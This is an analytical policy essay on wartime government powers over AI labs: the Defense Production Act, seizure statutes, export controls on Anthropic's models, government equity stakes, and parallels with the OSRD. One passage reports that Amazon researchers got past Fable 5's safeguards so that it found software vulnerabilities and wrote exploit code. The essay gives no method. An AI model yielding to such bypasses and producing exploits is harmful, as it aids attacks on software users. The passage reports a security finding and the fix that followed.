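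### Claude in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The American military was using Claude when the war began, although it had just blacklisted Anthropic, the model's maker. It had also used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the raid. Amodei denied this and said the company had no objection.

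In Iran the military used Maven, a Palantir system that helps officers find and choose targets and that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

The cause of that strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether Claude influenced the choice of target, or whether officers using the same outdated intelligence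 would have made the same mistake without AI.

In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. This fits the undisputed evidence in Judge Lin's court that Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to Claude. The company had no technical way to enforce its limits and would probably not have known if the military broke them.

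The limits would not have prevented the strike. Anthropic objected to weapons that kill without a human decision, but had no rule against software that suggests targets to an officer. An officer who has to approve hundreds of targets a day may not examine each one carefully, so the practical difference between the two kinds of system could become small.

### Who decided how OSRD weapons were used

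OSRD contractors do not seem to have demanded terms like Anthropic's. They bargained over patents, overhead and liability, and let the military decide how to use their inventions. Their contracts covered only the research, so they would have been an odd place to set rules for that use. A radar set also has fewer uses than a general AI model, and nobody worried that the Navy would use one against the American public.

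The clearest exceptions involved the atomic bomb. In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The next month Leo Szilard, a physicist at the same laboratory, gathered about 70 signatures for a petition to the president. Neither appeal changed the decision. The scientists acted as individuals, and the university did not threaten to withhold anything. The Army had taken over the uranium contracts from the OSRD two years earlier.

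With the proximity fuze, the military restricted use and the scientists wanted more of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff long refused to let troops fire the fuze over enemy land, in case the Germans recovered a dud and copied it. Bush pressed them to lift the ban, and they did so in late 1944.

Some contractors' leaders had a say in how the government used their work because they held official positions. Bush, Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, sat on the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman in 1945 to use the bomb. Amodei had no comparable government position, so Anthropic tried to secure its limits in the contract.

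## How priority orders would work on an AI company

Hegseth never carried out his February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided how much the act lets the government demand from an AI lab. Some demands would be routine, since the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year and most suppliers simply fill them. Others would extend the act well beyond goods like steel and aircraft parts.

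### Whether the act is still in force

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11. Congress has always given it an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Recent renewals have been short. Most of the act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November, but only until January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, one sentence in a stopgap funding law, changed only the date (Congressional Record, 2026).

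Congress will most likely pass another stopgap funding bill, probably lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). That bill could easily extend the act too, as the last one did. If Congress let the act lapse again, the government could not place new orders under Title I, though an older law would still authorize some orders for the armed forces.

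A few sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies from lawsuits over orders they obeyed. Another lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defense with some protection from antitrust law, much like the waivers that let drug companies cooperate on penicillin.

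A House bill would make bigger changes. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies quite freely and would certainly declare one in a major war, so this limit is weaker than it sounds, though it might have mattered in a contract dispute like Anthropic's. The bill had no Senate companion in August, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

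Recent administrations have mostly used the Defense Production Act to spend money. In October, for instance, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

### The three powers in Title I

The opening sentence of Title I, now 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), gives the president three powers. The first, priority, is the power to require a company to perform contracts that are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others.

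The second is required acceptance, which stops a company from turning down a contract to avoid giving it priority. The president can require any person "capable of their performance" to accept such contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers things a company does not normally sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, think it does. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his view that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. The statute partly supports Baker's narrower reading, since it authorizes required acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority normally concerns the order in which a company does its existing work.

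The third power, allocation, lets the president divide materials, services and facilities among users, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent national defense seems to require. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, and has barely used it since. Baker calls the statute's wording the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

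The current law uses almost the same words that Congress used in 1941 and 1942 for goods in short supply. In 1944 the Supreme Court read those words broadly, letting the government cut off a Washington fuel dealer's oil supply because the dealer had broken the rationing rules. An AI company would have to explain why a court should read them more narrowly today.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to civilians. An order to a single lab would probably not need such a finding, because the statute's wording requires it only for controls on general distribution. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes it as a condition on Title I as a whole.

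### From order to delivery

The president has delegated most of these powers. The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which covers most industrial goods and services. Commerce authorizes other departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, to place rated orders. Companies that receive a rated order must generally pass the rating on to their suppliers.

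Priority orders carry one of two ratings, DX or DO. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and a DO order goes ahead of anything unrated. Most rated military orders are DO. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense reserves DX for a few programs of the highest urgency, such as ballistic missile submarines. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a DX rating for AI supplies.

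Suppose the Navy wants an AI lab to process ten million requests a day from its logistics offices. The Navy sends an order with a DO rating, a signature, a statement that the order is rated, and a definite delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count). The lab has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 if the rating is DX. It cannot charge the Navy more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If it cannot start on the date requested, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must also refuse a date that would delay rated orders it accepted earlier, unless the new order has a higher rating.

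The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, also lists grounds on which a company may refuse a priority order. The table gives the main ones, with examples of how they might come up at an AI lab.

| The company may refuse if | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | The government rejects the lab's usage restrictions |
| It does not supply the item or perform the service | The government wants a retrained model |
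| It makes or acquires the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years | The government wants an unreleased model |
| The buyer is a company that makes the same item or performs the same service | A rival lab with a rated contract orders the first lab's model |

These grounds for rejecting an order give a company limited protection, because the Commerce Department can direct it to accept the order anyway. They are defaults set by regulation, and only the limits in the statute and the Constitution would bind a determined president.

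A company that willfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. Anthropic took in that much about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would not matter to it, but the threat of prison would. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

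Under the Defense Production Act, customers cannot collect damages for delays caused by a company following a rated order. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military work came first. A jury awarded the airline more than $20 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976, holding that the protection covered even informal government requests for priority. The act does not stop customers from leaving, though, and an AI lab's customers can switch suppliers much more easily than an airline waiting for a jet.

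The act gives a company immunity from some claims but doesn't promise that the government will cover its losses. Chemical companies that made Agent Orange under rated orders later paid to settle lawsuits from veterans, and in 1996 the Supreme Court decided that the government did not have to reimburse two of the companies. DuPont had made the government take on all the risk at Hanford before it agreed to build anything, but a company that must accept an order is in a poor position to insist on the same terms.

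### First place in the queue

The easiest thing for the government to demand is earlier access to a model the lab already sells. When compute is short, labs limit how much customers can use, and a rated order would put the government's requests ahead of everyone else's. Rozenshtein considers this power well established and notes that the government regularly uses it for software and IT services.

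The government would argue that it wants only the same product at the same price, ahead of other customers. The lab could reply that the order is too large to fill by the date given, and the regulation would then require it to offer a later date. A lab would struggle to argue that the act does not cover AI, because President Biden used a different part of it, Title VII, to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans criticized that order as overreach, and President Trump has since rescinded it, but it still makes the argument harder.

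A queue order would also cost the lab less than an OSRD contract would have, because the government would pay the commercial price, not just the lab's costs. The lab would lose money mainly if the customers it delayed left permanently. Its usage restrictions would still apply as part of its regular terms, so a lab that strongly objects to some military uses could fill the order without dropping those restrictions.

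### A fixed share of a data center

The government would have to use allocation, not a priority order, to reserve a tenth of a data center for whatever it may need, because a priority order applies to particular work with a delivery date. Commerce's regulation provides for a "set-aside", an order to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived.

The government would argue that a data center is a facility, that compute is scarce, and that the statute lets the president allocate facilities on almost any conditions. A lab could reply that the government has hardly used the allocation power in seventy years, and that the lab rents computers for its own work and does not sell computing capacity. Not selling capacity is a reason to refuse an ordinary rated order, but it is a weaker argument against an allocation, which does not depend on what the company sells.

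The government could avoid the argument by sending a rated order to the cloud company instead. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI's computing power at Abilene, also sells computing power to other customers, so it would have no obvious ground for refusing. It would have to fill the order even if OpenAI got less, and OpenAI could not collect damages for the shortfall. OpenAI's best protection would be to have already accepted a rated contract of its own, because it could pass that rating on to Oracle. A lab that wants to keep its compute in a war may therefore have a reason to ask for rated work.

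The government would then have machines but no model. It could run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but it would need a lab's cooperation or another order to run the best models.

### The same model without usage restrictions

Hegseth probably wanted this in February. Both sides would agree on what the government is asking for but disagree on whether it is a new product.

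The government would say that the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could place a priority order and have Commerce override the lab's right to insist on its regular terms. Or it could use allocation and treat removing the lab's restrictions as one of the "conditions" the statute mentions. The lab would say that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, that it doesn't offer anyone an unrestricted version, and that the act does not clearly require it to start.

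Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. Anthropic's conduct may also help the government a little. The company had dropped most of its restrictions for the military, which makes them look like contract terms that vary by buyer, but it never dropped the two in dispute for anyone.

The lab could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive branch claim a power of great economic or political importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reasonably reply that Congress obviously meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry. The doctrine would probably do little against a queue order.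 It would help the lab more the further the government's demand went beyond selling existing products sooner.

Even if the government won, it might not get what it wanted, because labs train their models to refuse some requests and changing the contract would not remove those refusals.

### A retrained model

The government might therefore order the lab to train the refusals out. The company has the better argument against that order, because a model with different behavior looks much more like a new product. If Baker is right that the act does not clearly require companies to make new products, the order would fail.

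The act's text gives the government some support, because it defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could fit that definition. The government could also argue that labs already customize models for paying customers, so retraining is a service they perform. That argument would be fairly good against a lab that sells customization, but weaker against one that has never sold a version without its main safeguards.

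Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis because it explicitly authorizes compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it considers dangerous.

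The company could also object on free speech grounds. If deciding how a model should answer is an editorial choice, forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The objection seems weaker for a model that only soldiers would use, since nobody would mistake its answers for the company's public views. It would be stronger if the government wanted to change the version the public uses.

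The government could also order a copy of the weights and pay someone else to retrain the model. The lab's staff would then not have to do the work, but the leading labs do not sell the weights of their best models for buyers to modify, so the company could again say that it does not supply what the government wants.

The government may not need to win any of these arguments, because companies often negotiate rather than find out who would win. Baker observes that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough leverage. The government can also make other threats. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

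### Contracts and priority ratings in the 1940s

OSRD contractors were free to refuse research, but they depended on suppliers who were subject to priority orders. A laboratory building radar sets needed copper, steel and vacuum tubes, and a supplier busy with rated military work would take a long time to get to an unrated request. The OSRD therefore had to get priority ratings for its contractors' projects.

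The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, was mainly responsible for this system. It could tell factories what to make and what to stop making, and civilian car production ended within weeks. In September 1942 its chairman, Donald Nelson, at first refused Groves the highest rating for the atomic bomb project. He approved it after Groves, by his own account, said he would have to advise Roosevelt to abandon the project because the board would not cooperate.

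Priority ratings became less useful as agencies handed out more of them. By 1942 a factory could have a high rating and still find no copper, because too many others had the same rating. The War Production Board responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminum to divide among its contractors. A modern government that gave every AI project its top rating would face the same problem, and would eventually have to decide how many chips each project gets.

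The wartime priority orders mostly applied to suppliers of materials, which left the research contracts voluntary. The same division could work for AI. A lab that chose to sign a government contract would benefit from a rating that put its chip orders ahead of other buyers' orders. A lab that had not signed would have to wait for its chips and would have the most reason to complain.

### What an order cannot obtain

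Rated orders are a poor way to get new ideas. The statute excludes contracts of employment from the priority power, so an order binds the company but leaves its researchers free to quit. The order also has to specify a deliverable and a date. The government could order a report on a new training method by June 1, but a bored or resentful team could deliver a competent report with nothing useful in it. It would be very hard for a judge to detect that lack of effort, although a judge can tell when a company has refused an order.

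In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines, hoping the miners would go to copper mines that were short of workers, but many took other jobs instead. The owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958. A government that shut down a lab's consumer products to free its researchers for military work might have as much trouble redirecting them, since many could afford not to work at all.

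Orders would work better for tasks that labs already know how to do. Running a model on a military network or training it on a new set of documents takes skill, but a small group of willing employees could probably manage it. Most OSRD projects began with problems that scientists did not yet know how to solve, which is one reason the OSRD gave them so much freedom.

AI may change what a priority order can obtain. If existing models can do a growing share of research, the government could order extensive access to them and use it to look for new methods. That would be an order for an existing product, which the act covers most clearly, and it would need much less help from the lab's researchers.

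## Seizure, release controls and state shareholding

The government cannot take over a company for disobeying a rated order under the Defense Production Act. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition private property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The government would therefore need other laws to control an AI lab directly. It could seize the lab's facilities, control which models the lab releases, or own part of the company. It has never seized an AI lab, but it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and it has taken shares in about 40 companies, mostly in other industries.

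### Plant seizures in the Second World War

Congress passed the Selective Training and Service Act in September 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. The act set up the draft, and its section 9 let the president order war supplies from any company able to make them. The company had to fill that order before its others. If it refused, the government could take over the plant and pay a fair rent.

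Section 9 covered products, so the OSRD's contractors were free to decline research. A radio company could safely turn down a research contract from Bush, but not a Navy order for radios. It is hard to tell whether the law made companies more willing to sign with the OSRD, though those that held out over patents do not seem to have feared it.

The government took over the facilities of several dozen companies during the war, usually to end a strike or enforce a labor ruling, and seldom because a company had refused an order. In June 1941 a strike stopped work at North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, California, and Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to reopen it. The strikers returned within days, the company's managers kept running production, and the Army left in early July.

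The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, went much worse. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow a government ruling about the company's union, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government soon gave the property back, but in December the Army took over Ward's stores and warehouses in seven cities. Ward's executives would not cooperate, and the Army had trouble running the seized stores separately from the rest of the business.

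A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that this seizure was illegal, because the law covered production and Ward's was a retailer. An appeals court disagreed in June. The Army returned the property in October, before the Supreme Court could rule.

Seizing an AI lab whose managers and researchers agreed to stay would resemble the seizure of North American Aviation. If they objected, the government would face the same problem the Army had at Ward's, but with employees who are much harder to replace.

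### The steel case

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on any statute. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president could not do this alone. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes.

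Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of North American Aviation, but he did not accept it as a precedent for Truman's.

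A president who wants to seize an AI lab therefore needs a statute. Two statutes, one of which is still in force, allowed some seizures in 1952, but Truman's lawyers admitted that the government had not met the conditions of either.

### What the surviving laws cover

That law is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816 (*Utilization of industry*). It closely resembles the 1940 law. The president places an order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the company refuses the order, fails to give it precedence, or delivers goods of the wrong quality, the president may take "immediate possession" of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce the goods. Anyone who willfully disobeys the order risks three years in prison.

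If the Army ordered a $200 million military model from an AI lab, the government would first have to notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, as it must for any order above $25 million. Either house can disapprove the order during that time. Long recesses do not count toward the 60 days, so the wait could last several months. The Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in 1983, and lawyers could argue about how much of this procedure survives. The president is also supposed to consult the National Security Resources Board, which has not existed since 1953.

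The Army could avoid the wait by placing an order for less than $25 million, about three hours of Anthropic's sales. Refusing that order would then be enough to justify taking the plant.

The law's wording creates bigger problems. A data center could easily count as an "other facility", but it is doubtful that it produces "articles or materials". A lab that answers requests over a network is selling a service, and this law does not mention services, whereas the Defense Production Act covers them explicitly. A copy of the weights looks more like an article, but in a 2015 trade case about dental aligners, a federal appeals court decided that "articles" meant physical goods, not digital files sent electronically. The Ward's litigation suggests that some judges would read the words more broadly during a war.

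The law also lets the government seize only facilities that belong to the company that refused an order. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so seizing their facilities might give the government some offices and very few chips. The government could send its order to the cloud company instead, but if that company accepted, the government would have no grounds to seize its facilities.

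A second law, 10 U.S.C. 4882, applies only in war or when war is imminent, and has no waiting period. It lets the president seize a plant that can manufacture arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses an order (U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*). A third law, 50 U.S.C. 82, lets the president take over a factory even without a contract, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50, §82*, which describes a factory as any place used to make or assemble things.

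All three laws fit a chip factory much better than an AI lab. A government that wanted to seize a lab would probably ask Congress for a new law, and in a major war it might get one quickly. Congress passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after Pearl Harbor.

### The price of a trillion-dollar company

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which normally means the market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public on November 19 (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). Its shares ended that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).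 Buying it at that price, nearly $800 billion higher than six months earlier, would cost more than a year's defense budget.

The surviving laws provide for rent, not purchase, and nobody knows what a fair rent for an AI lab would be. A rent based on current profits might be close to zero, because Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter. A 5 percent annual return on $1.75 trillion would be about $88 billion, more than the company's yearly sales at its third-quarter pace. The government might argue that it owed rent only on the offices and machines it had taken, while shareholders would argue that it had taken the whole business.

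A 1949 Supreme Court case would help the shareholders. The Army had taken over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years during the war, leaving the laundry unable to serve its regular customers. The Court decided that the government had to consider the value of those lost customers as well as rent for the building and machines. If a temporary seizure of Anthropic drove away enough customers to reduce the company's value by a tenth, the government could owe $175 billion for that loss alone.

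The government would need only part of the money at first. Under 50 U.S.C. 82, the president sets the amount, and an owner who disagrees receives half of it immediately and can sue for the rest. If the president set the rent at $20 billion and the company disputed it, the company would get $10 billion immediately and probably spend several years in litigation over the rest. The share price might also have fallen sharply by the time of a seizure, since a war that made one likely would probably hurt AI stocks.

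The government would also have to pay to operate the lab, which would cost about $70 billion a year for Anthropic. If it kept selling to the lab's customers, their payments would cover most of that, but the government would have less compute for its own work. If it used all the compute for the war, taxpayers would have to cover the full operating cost.

### What is left if the staff resign

None of these laws requires anyone to keep working at a seized plant. The 1948 act authorizes the government to seize facilities and expressly leaves employment standards in force. If the government seized a lab, many of its researchers could leave within days.

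The government would still have whatever weights, code and training data it had secured. A small team could probably keep an existing model running for months, but improving it would be much harder. The government could also bring in a rival lab. In 1942 the Army seized the S. A. Woods Machine Company in Boston, whose managers would not accept a labor ruling, and hired a Texas company to run it. Engineers from another AI lab would need time to learn the system, and some might refuse to help.

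An AI lab's market price includes the value of what investors expect its researchers to invent. If the government seized a lab and paid that price as compensation, it could pay for those inventions and then lose the researchers expected to produce them.

It would be far cheaper for the military to keep a model it already has. Anthropic had no way to shut down the Pentagon's copy of Claude. If the Pentagon kept using that copy after its contract ended, or used it in ways the contract forbade, Anthropic could sue for damages but might struggle to get a court to stop it. The copy would become outdated, though that might not matter in a short war.

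### The export controls of June 2026

Release controls are the form of direct control that the government has used on AI labs. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was for general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

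At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

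American export law allows this because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even when it happens in a San Francisco office. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule first. The 2018 export control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

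The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but according to Roytburg, dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells rival models, so some analysts doubted its motives too.

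On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocked harmless coding requests more often.

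OpenAI restricted the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without any directive. On June 26 it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company did this at the government's request, and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

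### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes this as access for up to thirty days before public release. The order called for a "voluntary framework" to set out the details. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

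Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On this view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and the June directive was a warning to every lab of what might happen if it refused. The Center generally opposes the Trump administration, but others with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

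In the order, the administration disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and predicted that courts would block any attempt. This is a good argument against a general permit system, but the directive to Anthropic relied on export law. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on the directive.

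The critics seem to be right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI could presumably have ignored the government's request without breaking a law, but doing so would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A proper licensing system would at least have public rules and a way to appeal.

The lack of rules also makes it hard to tell a safety measure from retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use rather than acting on serious fear of the model. Conner's article for the Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

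Such a statute might itself face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case they are.

### Government shareholding

According to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), the federal government now owns stakes in 40 companies, in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The best known is Intel. In August 2025 the government became its largest shareholder by acquiring a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion, much of which was grant money that Intel was already expecting.

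Klaassen's article presents these stakes as bids for control, but the formal rights vary widely. At Intel, the government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The government probably gets more influence from the president's public comments. Two weeks before announcing the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

The government has much stronger rights at U.S. Steel, where it holds a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, including plant closures and a move of the headquarters. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. At MP Materials, a rare earths company, the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's products. The price guarantee is an ordinary contract, and it probably does more than the shares to make the company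 produce what the Pentagon wants.

None of the leading AI labs appears to be among the 40 companies. In June 2026, however, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, in talks that The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described as early. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). There were no reports of a completed deal with either lab by early December.

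Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the largest AI companies, according to a Cato Institute post (2026) that criticizes both his plan and Trump's purchases. At market prices, half of Anthropic would cost about $875 billion. Even a stake that large might not give the government control, because the founders would keep their majority of the votes on most matters. A golden share would be cheaper and more useful.

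Owning shares would also give the government a reason to want high sales. It would lose money whenever it delayed a model or diverted compute to military work, and rival labs would reasonably wonder whether they were competing for contracts on equal terms.

### Comparing the three

| | Seizure | Release control | Shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Very little directly | About $88 billion for 5 percent of Anthropic, or nothing if a lab donates the shares |
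| Speed | Months for a large order under the 1948 law, less in a war | Hours | Weeks or months of negotiation |
| Legal risk | High, since the laws cover goods and factories | Fairly low for one directive, higher for a general permit system | Low if the company agrees |
| What the government gets | Premises, some machines and perhaps the model | Power to stop, delay or limit a release | Income, and a veto if the terms include one |

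Release control is the cheapest and fastest of the three measures, which is probably why the government used it first. It can keep a dangerous model away from an enemy, but it cannot make a lab develop a better sonar system. It can also hinder research, as it did when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's models.

A release control could still make a lab more willing to accept a research contract. If the government has forbidden the lab to sell its newest model, the lab loses fewer sales by diverting compute, and a contract that covers only its costs looks better than leaving the machines idle. The lab would be free to refuse only in the limited sense that DuPont was.

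Something like this may already have happened in June. In the post announcing Fable's return, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, teams to work on "shared government priorities", and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing. The OSRD would have paid a contractor's costs for such help, but the post does not mention payment or how much compute the government will get.

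## Whether independent firms push a government from contracts to compulsion

It is easy to look at the AI labs' revenue and conclude that contracts cannot mobilize them in a war. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Contracts work by offering a contractor something it lacks.
2. AI labs lack very little that a government can pay for.
3. They can therefore refuse a contract or set their own terms.
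4. A government at war cannot accept a refusal, so it will compel them.

Some people in the industry believe that AI companies could provoke the government into taking control of their technology. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that Silicon Valley cannot threaten everyone's white-collar job and also let down the military without causing "the nationalization of our technology", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Karp has a stake in the matter, because Palantir sells the military software that relies on other companies' models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, said in March 2026 that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

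### Contractors that did not need the money

The argument assumes a needy contractor, which describes MIT in 1940 much better than DuPont. DuPont wanted neither a fee nor patents, and the drug companies paid for their own work on penicillin. These companies still cooperated because the government could protect DuPont from the cost of a ruinous accident and could give the drug companies clinical tests and antitrust waivers. A contract only has to leave a company better off than refusing would, and the company may count its reputation or conscience when it compares the two.

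This weakens the argument but does not refute it. If a lab already has money, the government has to find something else the lab wants.

### What the labs still need from a government

Help with electricity is probably the most useful support the government could offer. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about five times the power load for computing at Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic. The federal government would speed up permits, address supply shortages and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing firms would have to make security commitments. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* makes a similar case for federal help, based on how much power the companies expect to need.

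A lab cannot get a federal permit from anyone else, so this offer could be worth more to it than a research grant. But state and local officials control many of the permits a data center needs, and a company in a hurry can sometimes generate its own power instead of waiting for a grid connection, as xAI did with gas turbines next to its first Memphis data center.

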